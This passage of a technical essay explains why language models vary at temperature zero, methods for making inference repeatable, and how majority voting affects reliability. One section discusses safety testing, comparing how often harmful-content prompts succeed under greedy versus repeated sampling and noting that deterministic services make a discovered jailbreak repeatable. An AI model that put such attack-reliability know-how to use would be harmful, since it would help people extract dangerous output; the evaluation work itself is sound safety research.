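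Other models are less sensitive to temperature. *3DCodeBench* (2026) had three of Google's Gemini 3 models write programs that build three-dimensional objects. For the two stronger models, Flash and Pro, temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1 gave results too close to tell apart. The smallest model, Flash Lite, did best at 0.7, and all three did worst at 2. With greedy decoding, the smaller models also produced far more text while "thinking" before they answered. Flash Lite used about 63,000 thinking tokens per task at temperature zero.

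Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee the same answer when a prompt is reworded. "Is 561 prime?" and "Is 561 a prime number?" are different inputs, so the model computes different scores for them, and the most probable answer may change. Getting the same answer to the first question a hundred times doesn't show that the second question would get that answer too.

### What each method offers

Greedy decoding offers repeatability in principle, although in practice rounding and the way servers batch requests can change its answers.

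When a language model samples its answers, a tester can estimate how often it gives each kind of answer. If the model, prompt and settings stay the same, and each run uses fresh random draws, the answers are independent samples, so the formulas for random testing apply. For example, 300 harmless answers in a row support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt less than 1% of the time. Small samples are much less informative. With 32 answers, Hoeffding's formula guarantees only that the estimated rate of harmful answers is within 24 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence. Joshi and colleagues quote this formula but suggest that 32 answers can give a "sharply concentrated" estimate.

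Such an estimate holds only for the settings that produced it. In the table above, the agent escalates 8.7% of cases at temperature 0.5 and 25.5% at temperature 2, even though the model's scores are the same. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) measured this effect by asking models to suggest travel destinations. In all six set-ups, the suggestions became more varied as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1, though the results at 0 and 0.2 were almost the same. Rounding and batching can also shift the frequencies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that they noticeably change token probabilities that lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

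Neither greedy decoding nor sampling guarantees a limit on how often a language model is wrong, because the model's answers have no proven error bound like the one for Freivalds' check.

### What providers allow and promise

People who run a model on their own computers can choose any of these settings, but a company that hosts a model decides which ones its users can change. Anthropic has been allowing fewer choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept either a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to *Request and Response*, a manual page for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

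Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't support these two settings or top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the settings. A request sent directly to Anthropic that sets a temperature returns an error, according to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a third-party guide. Users of this model therefore can't ask for greedy decoding and have to treat each answer as a sample.

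Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may lack the company's watermark if a user changes any of the three settings, so users can apparently still change all three.

Google's Gemini 3 models accepted both a seed and temperatures from 0 to 2 when *3DCodeBench* tested them. At temperature zero, the final outputs were nearly identical across seeds, but the thinking before them differed more. Pure greedy decoding does not use the seed, so either the models did not choose their thinking tokens greedily or something other than the seed varied.

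OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023. Hydari and Iqbal note that such settings may be only "best-effort" because a company can change the system behind its service. In its 2024 documentation, OpenAI promised "mostly consistent" output, according to Joshi and colleagues. It also offered a system fingerprint, a code that helps users notice when OpenAI has changed that system. Anthropic has stated that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs, according to the *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide*.

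### The case against deterministic inference

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue that providers should not aim for identical output at all, because deterministic inference hides what a model can do, how uncertain it is, and how often it is dangerous. They are replying to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that had shown how to make a model's output bit-for-bit identical regardless of what other requests the server is handling.

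Joshi and colleagues present five main comparisons between one greedy answer and several sampled ones, drawn mostly at temperature 0.7 with top-p of 0.9.

The first uses four tasks from GLUE, an older test of language understanding that includes deciding whether one sentence implies another. The researchers reworded the questions in three ways: paraphrasing them, making small changes to words or grammar, and rewriting them to be confusing. They divided each model's average accuracy on the reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals, so a model that is equally accurate on both scores 100%.

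In the second comparison, models labelled reviews and Reddit comments by sentiment or sarcasm after seeing four or eight examples. In the third, they summarised news articles while following instructions about length, content and style. The researchers sampled eight summaries and kept the one that best followed the instructions, breaking ties by the quality of the content.

The fourth comparison covers arithmetic word problems and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. The fifth uses prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text, such as instructions for building weapons.

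| Test | Model | One greedy answer | Several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | GPT-4o | Keeps 75–84% of its accuracy | Keeps 87–93%, by majority vote of 10 |
| Sentiment and sarcasm | Most open models | Baseline | 8–22 points more accurate, by majority vote of 16 |
| Summaries | LLaMA-3 | 48% meet all requirements | 64%, taking the best of 8 |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% correct | 82%, if any of 16 is correct |
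| Harmful prompts | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% succeed | 28%, if any of 8 is harmful |

Greedy decoding, however, did slightly better than voting when Vicuna-7B judged the sentiment of reworded sentences. On the labelling task, voting added only 5 to 10 points for the strong model LLaMA-3 70B. Voting helped most when a model's samples disagreed moderately. If nearly all the samples agree, a vote usually gives the same answer as greedy decoding, and if they are evenly split, there is no clear majority.

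### How strong the evidence is

These figures illustrate the argument but are weak evidence about real models. Joshi and colleagues call the values in their table of reasoning results "simulated", introduce the pattern in their safety results with "in our simulations", and label one of their accuracy graphs a placeholder.

The comparisons are also uneven, because sampling gets 8 to 16 tries to greedy decoding's one. Counting a question as solved if any of 16 answers is right makes little sense for yes-or-no questions, since 16 random guesses would include the right answer more than 99.99% of the time. A user who sees 16 answers still has to work out which one is right. In the summary test, the program chose among the eight summaries using the same scores later used to grade them. The result shows that the samples included good summaries, but a real user could benefit only if they could score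 summaries the same way.

A fairer test of sampling would compare one greedy answer with one sampled answer. The graphs for the labelling task include single samples, and for Mistral-7B the advantage over greedy decoding shrinks towards zero with fewer than four samples. The Phi-4 results suggest that sampling does worse in some settings, but these graphs can't show that because their colour scale starts at zero.

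The safety figures have the same problem. If every prompt had a 4% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, eight tries would produce at least one 28% of the time (1 − 0.96^8). A single sample would then be about as dangerous as the greedy answer, which was harmful for 3% of prompts. If the risk is instead concentrated in a few prompts, a single sample could be much more dangerous than the greedy answer. The published figures don't show how the risk is distributed.

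Joshi and colleagues also argue that greedy testing is more misleading for more capable models. They calculate the share of the risk over eight samples that a greedy test would miss. For Phi-2, a small model, attacks succeed 60% of the time under greedy decoding and 75% with eight samples, so a greedy test misses 15/75, or 20%, of the risk. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, it misses 25/28, or 89%. But among the five strongest models, the gap between the two success rates stays between 25 and 27 points, and the share rises because the greedy rate falls from 30% to 3%. The eight-sample rate also falls, from 55% to 28%, so the models that look safer under greedy decoding are also safer under sampling.

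Their central point about safety testing, which doesn't depend on any of these figures, is that a test that checks only one greedy answer can badly underestimate the danger, because chatbot users can ask for a new answer as often as they like. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time, someone who asks 16 times has about a 15% chance of getting one, even though the greedy answer may be harmless every time.

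### Repeatable arithmetic and varied answers

Thinking Machines Lab's method makes the arithmetic repeatable, and a decoder can still sample from the resulting probabilities. Joshi and colleagues instead treat greedy decoding as the form of "deterministic inference" that the company recommends. The argument against relying on one greedy answer does not apply to repeatable computation, since repeatable computation also allows sampling.

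Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with a short program. It loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, and gives each its own random number generator with the same seed. Both copies sample 40 tokens at temperature 0.8, choosing each from the 50 most probable tokens. If the software versions match and the program runs on a CPU instead of a GPU, the two copies should produce identical text.

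A safety tester can use seeds to get samples that are both varied and repeatable. Running a prompt with seeds 1 to 300 gives 300 samples, enough to estimate how often the answers are harmful. If seed 217 produces a harmful answer, the tester can reproduce it exactly, change the model, and run the same seed again.

Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend fixed seeds for evaluations, and their objection is to making identical output the default.

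Determinism also makes an attack on a public service reliable once someone has found it. If a prompt gets a harmful answer from a greedy model, it will keep working for anyone who copies it. The same is true of a service that samples with the same seed for every request, much as a composite number built to pass GMP's primality test passed for everyone. A service that samples should therefore draw a fresh, unpredictable seed for each request, which it can store privately in case an engineer needs to replay the answer.

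## Why a language model can vary at temperature zero, and the cost of preventing it

At temperature zero, a language model always picks the token with the highest score, yet the same prompt often doesn't produce the same text every time, even if nobody has changed the model or the software. Computers round the results of additions, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and a busy server adds them in a different order from a quiet one. This shifts the scores slightly, and occasionally a different token scores highest.

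### Why the order of addition matters

Language models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Servers commonly run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to about 1.008. If it starts with the 1, it rounds away each small number and the total stays at 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary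 digits, gives the same total in both orders here, but not for every set of numbers.

Longer sums have more possible results. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He summed eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their exact sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all tiny. A large language model performs billions of additions for every token, and rounding errors in each layer carry into the next.

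### How other people's requests change the order

Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to timing, which is a common explanation. A GPU, the kind of processor that runs most large models, has many cores working at once, and on this account it adds up their results in whatever order the cores finish.

Some GPU operations combine partial results in whatever order the cores finish, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this doesn't fully explain why a model's output varies at temperature zero. A GPU runs a small program called a kernel for each operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Nearly all the kernels that a trained model uses to produce text combine their partial results in a fixed order. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bit-for-bit identical.

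The order of addition depends on the number of requests in the batch. Suppose each request needs the sum 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, again with three significant digits. If there are many requests, the server gives each core one whole sum, and the core adds the numbers in order and gets 1,000. If there are only a few, some cores would sit idle, so the server splits each sum between two cores. One core adds 1,000 and 4 to get 1,000, the other adds 4 and 4 to get 8, and together they make 1,010. Each procedure gives the same result every time, so the sum changes only when the server switches from one to the other.

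A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's output bits don't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Most standard kernels aren't, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab notes that servers with other kinds of processors have the same problem.

The server can also regroup the numbers within a single request. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 150-token text. If the server reads 100 tokens as a prompt and then generates 50, it groups some of its sums differently than if it reads all 150 at once. The same can happen when it reuses results stored from an earlier turn of a conversation.

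### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions don't contradict each other, but every later token depends on the words before it. The 992 answers also diverged from one another later.

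The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones and repeated the test. All 1,000 answers were identical.

### When a small shift changes the token

Rounding can change which token the model chooses only if the top two scores are nearly tied. If rounding moves each score by at most e, the top two must be within 2e of each other, because in the worst case the leading score falls by e and the runner-up rises by e.

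In the customer-support example, "look up" scored 2.5 and "escalate" scored 1.35. Rounding would have to close that gap of 1.15, for example by moving each score 0.575 toward the other, before the agent could escalate the case instead.

Yuan and colleagues report a near-tie between two possible next words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In another run with the same prompt, the probabilities were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so it chose "have". The gap between the two words' logits, the scores from which the probabilities are computed, was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Adjacent BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step can cause this difference if the logits are in that range.

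Rounding can also change the output at higher temperatures, even with a fixed seed. The support agent looks up the order if its random draw is below 0.637. If the draw is 0.6369 and rounding moves the boundary to 0.6368, the agent escalates the case instead. This can happen whenever the draw is close to a boundary, even if no two tokens are nearly tied.

### Why rare flips change most long answers

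In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often a change of batch flips a token. They ran five open models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems, and compared each batched answer with a reference that didn't depend on the batch. They counted only the steps up to the first difference, because after that the model is continuing a different text. The token flipped in between 0.3% and 1.3% of these steps, depending on the model and the problems.

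If each token independently has a chance p of flipping, the probability that at least one token flips in an answer of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L. The table shows this probability for both ends of the measured range.

| Length of answer | Flip rate of 0.3% | Flip rate of 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 26% | 73% |
| 300 tokens | 59% | 98% |
| 1,000 tokens | 95% | More than 99.99% |

To keep the chance of any change in a 1,000-token answer below 1%, the flip rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

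The formula is only approximate, because the risk is concentrated in near-ties. None of the 1,000 answers about Feynman differed in the first 102 tokens, though a steady rate of 0.3% would have changed about a quarter of them by then. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula to predict how often answers would differ between types of GPU, estimating p from the gaps between the top two scores and the size of the shifts. Across 18 combinations of model, test and method, the predicted rate was typically about one and a half times the measured rate.

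Once one token differs between two runs, the rest of the text rarely matches. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 chat requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. Many answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most differed again almost immediately.

But the final answer often stays the same when the wording changes. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. Changing the load changed the wording of the response for 790 problems but the final answer for only 33. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, changing the load changed the wording for 484 problems and the answer for 16.

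### Accuracy and length on different hardware

The type and number of GPUs can also change the order of additions. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

The table gives results for AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult mathematics problems. The accuracy figures are standard deviations across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points. For length, the researchers calculated the standard deviation for each problem and averaged the results. FP16 is a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits.

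| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the first row as a variation of "up to 9%" in accuracy. That figure is a standard deviation, so it understates the difference between the best and worst results. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best set-up must have solved at least six more problems than the worst.

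The small number of problems makes the accuracy look especially unstable. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although nearly all its texts differed between set-ups. The reasoning models vary more partly because they write much longer texts, which creates more chances for the top token to change, and partly because their top two tokens are often very close in probability.

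The project page *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* advises anyone who publishes a score to state the type and number of GPUs and the batch size.

### Fixing the order inside each kernel

The most direct remedy is to write kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the three kinds of language-model operation that involve long sums.

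The hardest of these is attention, in which the model relates the current token to all the earlier ones. If the text is long, a single core would take too long to add everything up, so the server divides the work among several cores. A standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 or two groups of 500, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed group size, such as 256, which splits the same tokens into three full groups and a last one of 232. The number of groups then depends only on the length of the text.

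The guarantee is exact, but it covers only changes in the batch. A different type of GPU or software version may still change the results. The kernels are also slower, because they can't adapt to the amount of work. In the company's own test, 1,000 short answers from a small model took 26 seconds with standard kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of its two batch-invariant versions.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models on servers, now have built-in deterministic modes based on this idea. In SGLang, every request in a batch has to use the slower kernels even if only one request needs deterministic output. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed deterministic output, the rate fell by more than half, to 415.

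### Keeping more digits

Doing all the arithmetic in FP32 makes the shifts much smaller, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts each matrix to 32 bits just before using it. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of one reasoning model's answers on MATH500 differed between set-ups, compared with over 90% in BF16.

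LayerCast also reduces differences between types of GPU, which batch-invariant kernels alone do not. Cooper and colleagues compared three types, the A100, L40S and H100, using three models and four tests. In BF16, 31% to 100% of the answers differed between at least one pair of GPUs, compared with at most 0.51% with LayerCast.

However, adding more digits never brings the flip rate to zero. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two scores at 2.6 million positions. About 1% of the gaps were smaller than 0.1, and about 1 in 10,000 were smaller than 0.001. The share of gaps below a given size shrinks in proportion to that size, so shifts that are ten times smaller make flips only about ten times rarer.

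In BF16, changing the GPU typically moved the gap by 0.063. About 0.6% of positions have a gap that small, and half of the shifts harmlessly widen it, which gives a flip rate of around 0.3%. With LayerCast, the typical shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018. The same calculation gives about one flip per million tokens, or a 1% chance of a change in a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

LayerCast is also slow, taking 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as ordinary BF16 in tests by Chu and colleagues. The GPU has to read each matrix from memory in 32-bit form, which takes twice as long as reading it in 16-bit form.

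### Checking tokens and correcting them

Since few tokens flip, a server can generate text in the usual way and then correct the flips. LLM-42, the method of Gond and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The server generates a fixed number of tokens, such as 64, with its fast standard kernels, but doesn't send them to the user yet.
2. It recomputes all of them together in a pass that always has the same size, so the additions always happen in the same order.
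3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, along with the recomputed token at that point, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with the recomputed ones and carries on from there.

Checking 64 known tokens is much faster than generating them, because the server can process them all at once instead of one after another. Each check produces at least one final token, so the server can't get stuck. The checking pass gives exactly the same output when the batch changes, provided its kernels always use the same order of operations for inputs of the same size.

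LLM-42's main advantage is that users can choose deterministic output for individual requests. When one request in 11 was deterministic, it produced 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than the server produced with no deterministic requests. When all requests needed deterministic output, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline tests. The prototype somewhat slowed requests that didn't need deterministic output, because it paused them all during each check. It also couldn't reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation.

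MarginGate, the method of Chu and colleagues, recomputes a token only when the top two scores are nearly tied, meaning that the gap between them is below a threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, it checked 19% of the tokens and added 29% to the running time, compared with 65% for LLM-42.

The tie condition would make this method exact if anyone knew the largest possible shift, but the researchers could only measure shifts on a sample of prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B the largest was 0.91, so a threshold of twice that, 1.82, should have been enough. Yet with a threshold of 2, nearly 2% of the answers still differed from the reference, presumably because some shifts were larger than any in the sample. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until every answer in their tests matched, at 4, though a new prompt could still produce a larger shift.

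The time saved also depends on the model. A small DeepSeek reasoning model had so many near-ties that MarginGate had to check half of its tokens. This added 85% to the running time, more than the 72% that LLM-42 added by checking every token.

### The same arithmetic on every GPU

Different GPUs can produce different results even when tokens are checked. Manufacturers supply different kernels for each type of GPU, and the chips' matrix units round numbers in undocumented ways that change between generations.

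ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, avoids both problems. Its kernels use the GPU's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rather than the fast matrix units, and an international standard specifies every bit of that arithmetic's results. The dimensions of the matrices alone determine the order of additions. Like LayerCast, ReproFuse stores the parameters in 16 bits, but it converts them inside the processor after reading them from memory, which made it between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

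ReproFuse covers the linear layers, which multiply data by the model's parameters and account for most of the arithmetic. In all seven test multiplications, its results were identical to the last bit on all three types of GPU, while LayerCast's were identical in none of them. ReproFuse's results also stayed the same for any batch of up to 64 requests.

The attention step still uses each GPU's own kernels, so whole answers may differ between GPUs. In the full tests, only one answer did. In that answer, two tokens had exactly equal scores on the H100, but one scored about 0.000004 higher than the other on the other two GPUs. The final answer to the problem was the same on all three.

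### Fixing the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues argue that the built-in deterministic modes are slower than they need to be. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but results can still vary because the server uses the batch size to choose between kernels and to set options such as how many parts to split a sum into. The deterministic modes avoid this by using one conservative kernel for each operation.

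The researchers' system, Detent, analyses the server's rules for choosing kernels and finds the few values that let the batch affect the choice. It found six such values for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Before the server starts, Detent spends about 10 to 20 minutes finding the fastest settings of these values for the expected traffic, then fixes them for every request.

Detent's typical time per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the standard server, while the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as the standard server. The highest figures for the built-in modes are partly due to requests arriving faster than the server could answer them. In two comparisons where each system ran within its capacity, the built-in modes took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

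Detent's speed depends on a good forecast of the traffic. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, settings tuned for short chats took up to 4.17 times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents. The operator can retune Detent when the traffic changes, but the new settings may add numbers in a different order and so change some answers. The guarantee therefore holds only for one model on one installation with one group of settings. It also requires the kernels to be batch-invariant, which Detent doesn't check.

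Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with their own version of LLM-42. Detent made every request deterministic and added 3.5% to 5.1% to the typical response time. LLM-42 took 15% to 20% longer than Detent, or about 20% to 26% longer than the standard server, even when only 2% of requests needed deterministic output. Gond and colleagues reported that LLM-42 added only 3% in the same situation. The two groups used different models of the H100 GPU and different versions of SGLang. When processing many long documents, LLM-42 was slightly faster than Detent as long as no more than a fifth of the requests needed deterministic output.

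The table compares the methods. The costs come from different models and hardware, so they show only roughly how the methods rank.

| Method | What can change without changing the text | Strength of the guarantee | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Other requests | Exact | 1.67 to 10.3 times standard latency in built-in modes |
| LayerCast | Other requests, type and number of GPUs | Differences are rare | 2.3 to 4.7 times standard running time |
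| LLM-42 | Other requests | Exact, for requests that ask for it | 3% to about 26% more latency than standard if 2% of requests need it |
| MarginGate | Other requests | Held in tests | 9% to 85% more running time |
| ReproFuse | Up to 64 requests in a batch, three types of GPU | Exact for linear layers only | 1/3.1 to 1/1.17 of LayerCast's running time |
| Detent | Other requests, reuse of stored work | Exact until the operator changes the settings | 1.04 to 1.17 times standard latency |

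Detent looks like the best choice for a company that wants all its output to be repeatable on one installation. LLM-42 suits a server where few requests need repeatable output and the operator doesn't want to replace any kernels. ReproFuse comes closest to solving the problem for people who need the same text on different types of GPU. People who use a model through a company's website depend on the company to apply any of these methods.

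### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

None of these methods makes the model more likely to be right. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 mathematics problems and measured an accuracy of 93.7% to 94.0% with the standard server, 93.6% with SGLang's deterministic mode and 93.5% to 94.2% with Detent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The model's answers to 33 problems changed with the load. Each problem has one correct answer, so when the model's answers differed, at least one was wrong. A deterministic server would give the same answer to each problem every time, but nothing in the method makes that answer more likely to be correct. Determinism would also hide the disagreement that could have warned a user to check.

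These methods also don't preserve an answer when the developer updates the model. They prevent rounding from changing the scores, but an update changes the parameters used to compute those scores, and can reverse choices even when the top scores were not close. Someone who needs to reproduce an old answer exactly has to keep the old model, along with the software, settings and type of GPU that produced it.

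## When repeating or checking a language model's answers makes them dependable

Repeating a randomised check makes it more reliable because each run has a proven minimum chance of success. A language model's answers have no such minimum, so repetition makes them more reliable on some questions and less reliable on others, and the user often can't tell which.

### Majority voting

The usual way to combine answers is to sample several and take the most common one, which researchers call self-consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. The most common of three answers is right if at least two samples are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

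| Chance that one sample is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | Nearly 0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | Nearly 0% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 59.4% | 57.7% | About 50% |

The last row shows why average accuracy is misleading. Single answers are right 60% of the time on average, but voting among five answers lowers accuracy to 57.7%. If every question had a 60% chance of being answered correctly, voting would raise accuracy to 68%. Here, voting raises accuracy on the half of the questions that the model usually gets right, but lowers it by more on the half that it usually gets wrong.

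With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of samples are right and the rest are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 7%, so the right answer wins if there are enough samples. But if 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, that answer wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy always improves with more samples, which is true only when the right answer is the most common one. It also reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

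### Independent samples can share mistakes

Fresh random draws make the samples independent for any one question, but their errors are correlated across questions because the same model and prompt produce them all. In the mixed example, 40% of answers are wrong overall. But if one sample is wrong, the question is probably hard, so the next sample for that question has a 62.5% chance of being wrong too.

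*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes the effect with a formula for the effective number of votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of votes cast and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes count as only 2.6, and no number of votes can count as more than 3.3. Even so, the formula can overstate the benefit of voting. In the mixed example, ρ is 0.375, so eight votes count as 2.2, which suggests a small improvement over one vote, but voting reduces accuracy. Giving each voter a different reasoning strategy to make their errors less alike did not help in the study.

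### How well voting works in practice

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose because the losses were mostly small. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, voting can lower its accuracy on that question by at most 10 points, whereas if it gets the question right 60% of the time, voting can raise its accuracy by up to 40.

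Voting is still worthwhile here for someone who cares only about average accuracy, but agreement among the samples is a poor reason to trust a particular answer. On the questions where the samples agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%, hardly better than guessing.

Stronger models also repeat their mistakes. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% of an ordinary single call. The model often misread a video in the same way across runs, such as by counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

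Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning before answering affects voting among repeated answers. The tests used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters. When the larger of two models got a MATH-500 problem wrong twice, the two answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. Matching errors are harder to outvote. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems that the model got right in fewer than half its samples fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. In a comparison of eight models on MATH-500, these effects roughly cancelled out, and voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned.

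Giving more weight to confident answers didn't help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five sets of problems, and none was reliably better than a plain vote.

Using different models reduces shared errors only if the models fail on different questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because the researchers chose it as the best using the same questions.

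### A million steps without an error

Voting works much better if a task consists of small steps that the model nearly always gets right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models writing out whole solutions had failed with more than about six disks.

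Their system, MAKER, used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, and made each move as follows:

1. A program gives the model a strategy for the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position it leads to.
3. The program discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The program keeps sampling replies until one has three more votes than any other.
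5. The position in the winning reply becomes the input for the next move.

If each reply is right with probability p, and the vote requires a lead of k, the right reply wins with probability at least

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is wrong and, in the worst case, all the wrong replies are identical. Without voting, the chance of getting through a million moves without an error is practically zero. With k = 3, about one vote in a billion fails, so the chance of completing every move correctly is about 99.9%. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

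The lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step. Voting on longer stretches would take far more computation, because the chance of getting every move in a stretch right falls exponentially with its length.

The formula assumes that the right reply is likely at every step. If the model were right only 40% of the time on a single move, and made the same mistake whenever it was wrong, the right reply would win the vote on that move only 23% of the time, which would cut the chance of solving the whole puzzle to about 23%.

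Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps. No step went wrong both times, which makes widespread shared errors unlikely, but the sample covered only about 1% of the steps. In the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce, especially when the program tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones.

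Several features of the task made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. All the model needed to know about the earlier moves was the position of the disks, which fitted in a short prompt. Each step had exactly one correct reply under that strategy, so the program could count votes by matching replies exactly. The researchers acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a long plan without mistakes, and they leave open which important tasks people can divide into such easy steps.

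### What disagreement reveals

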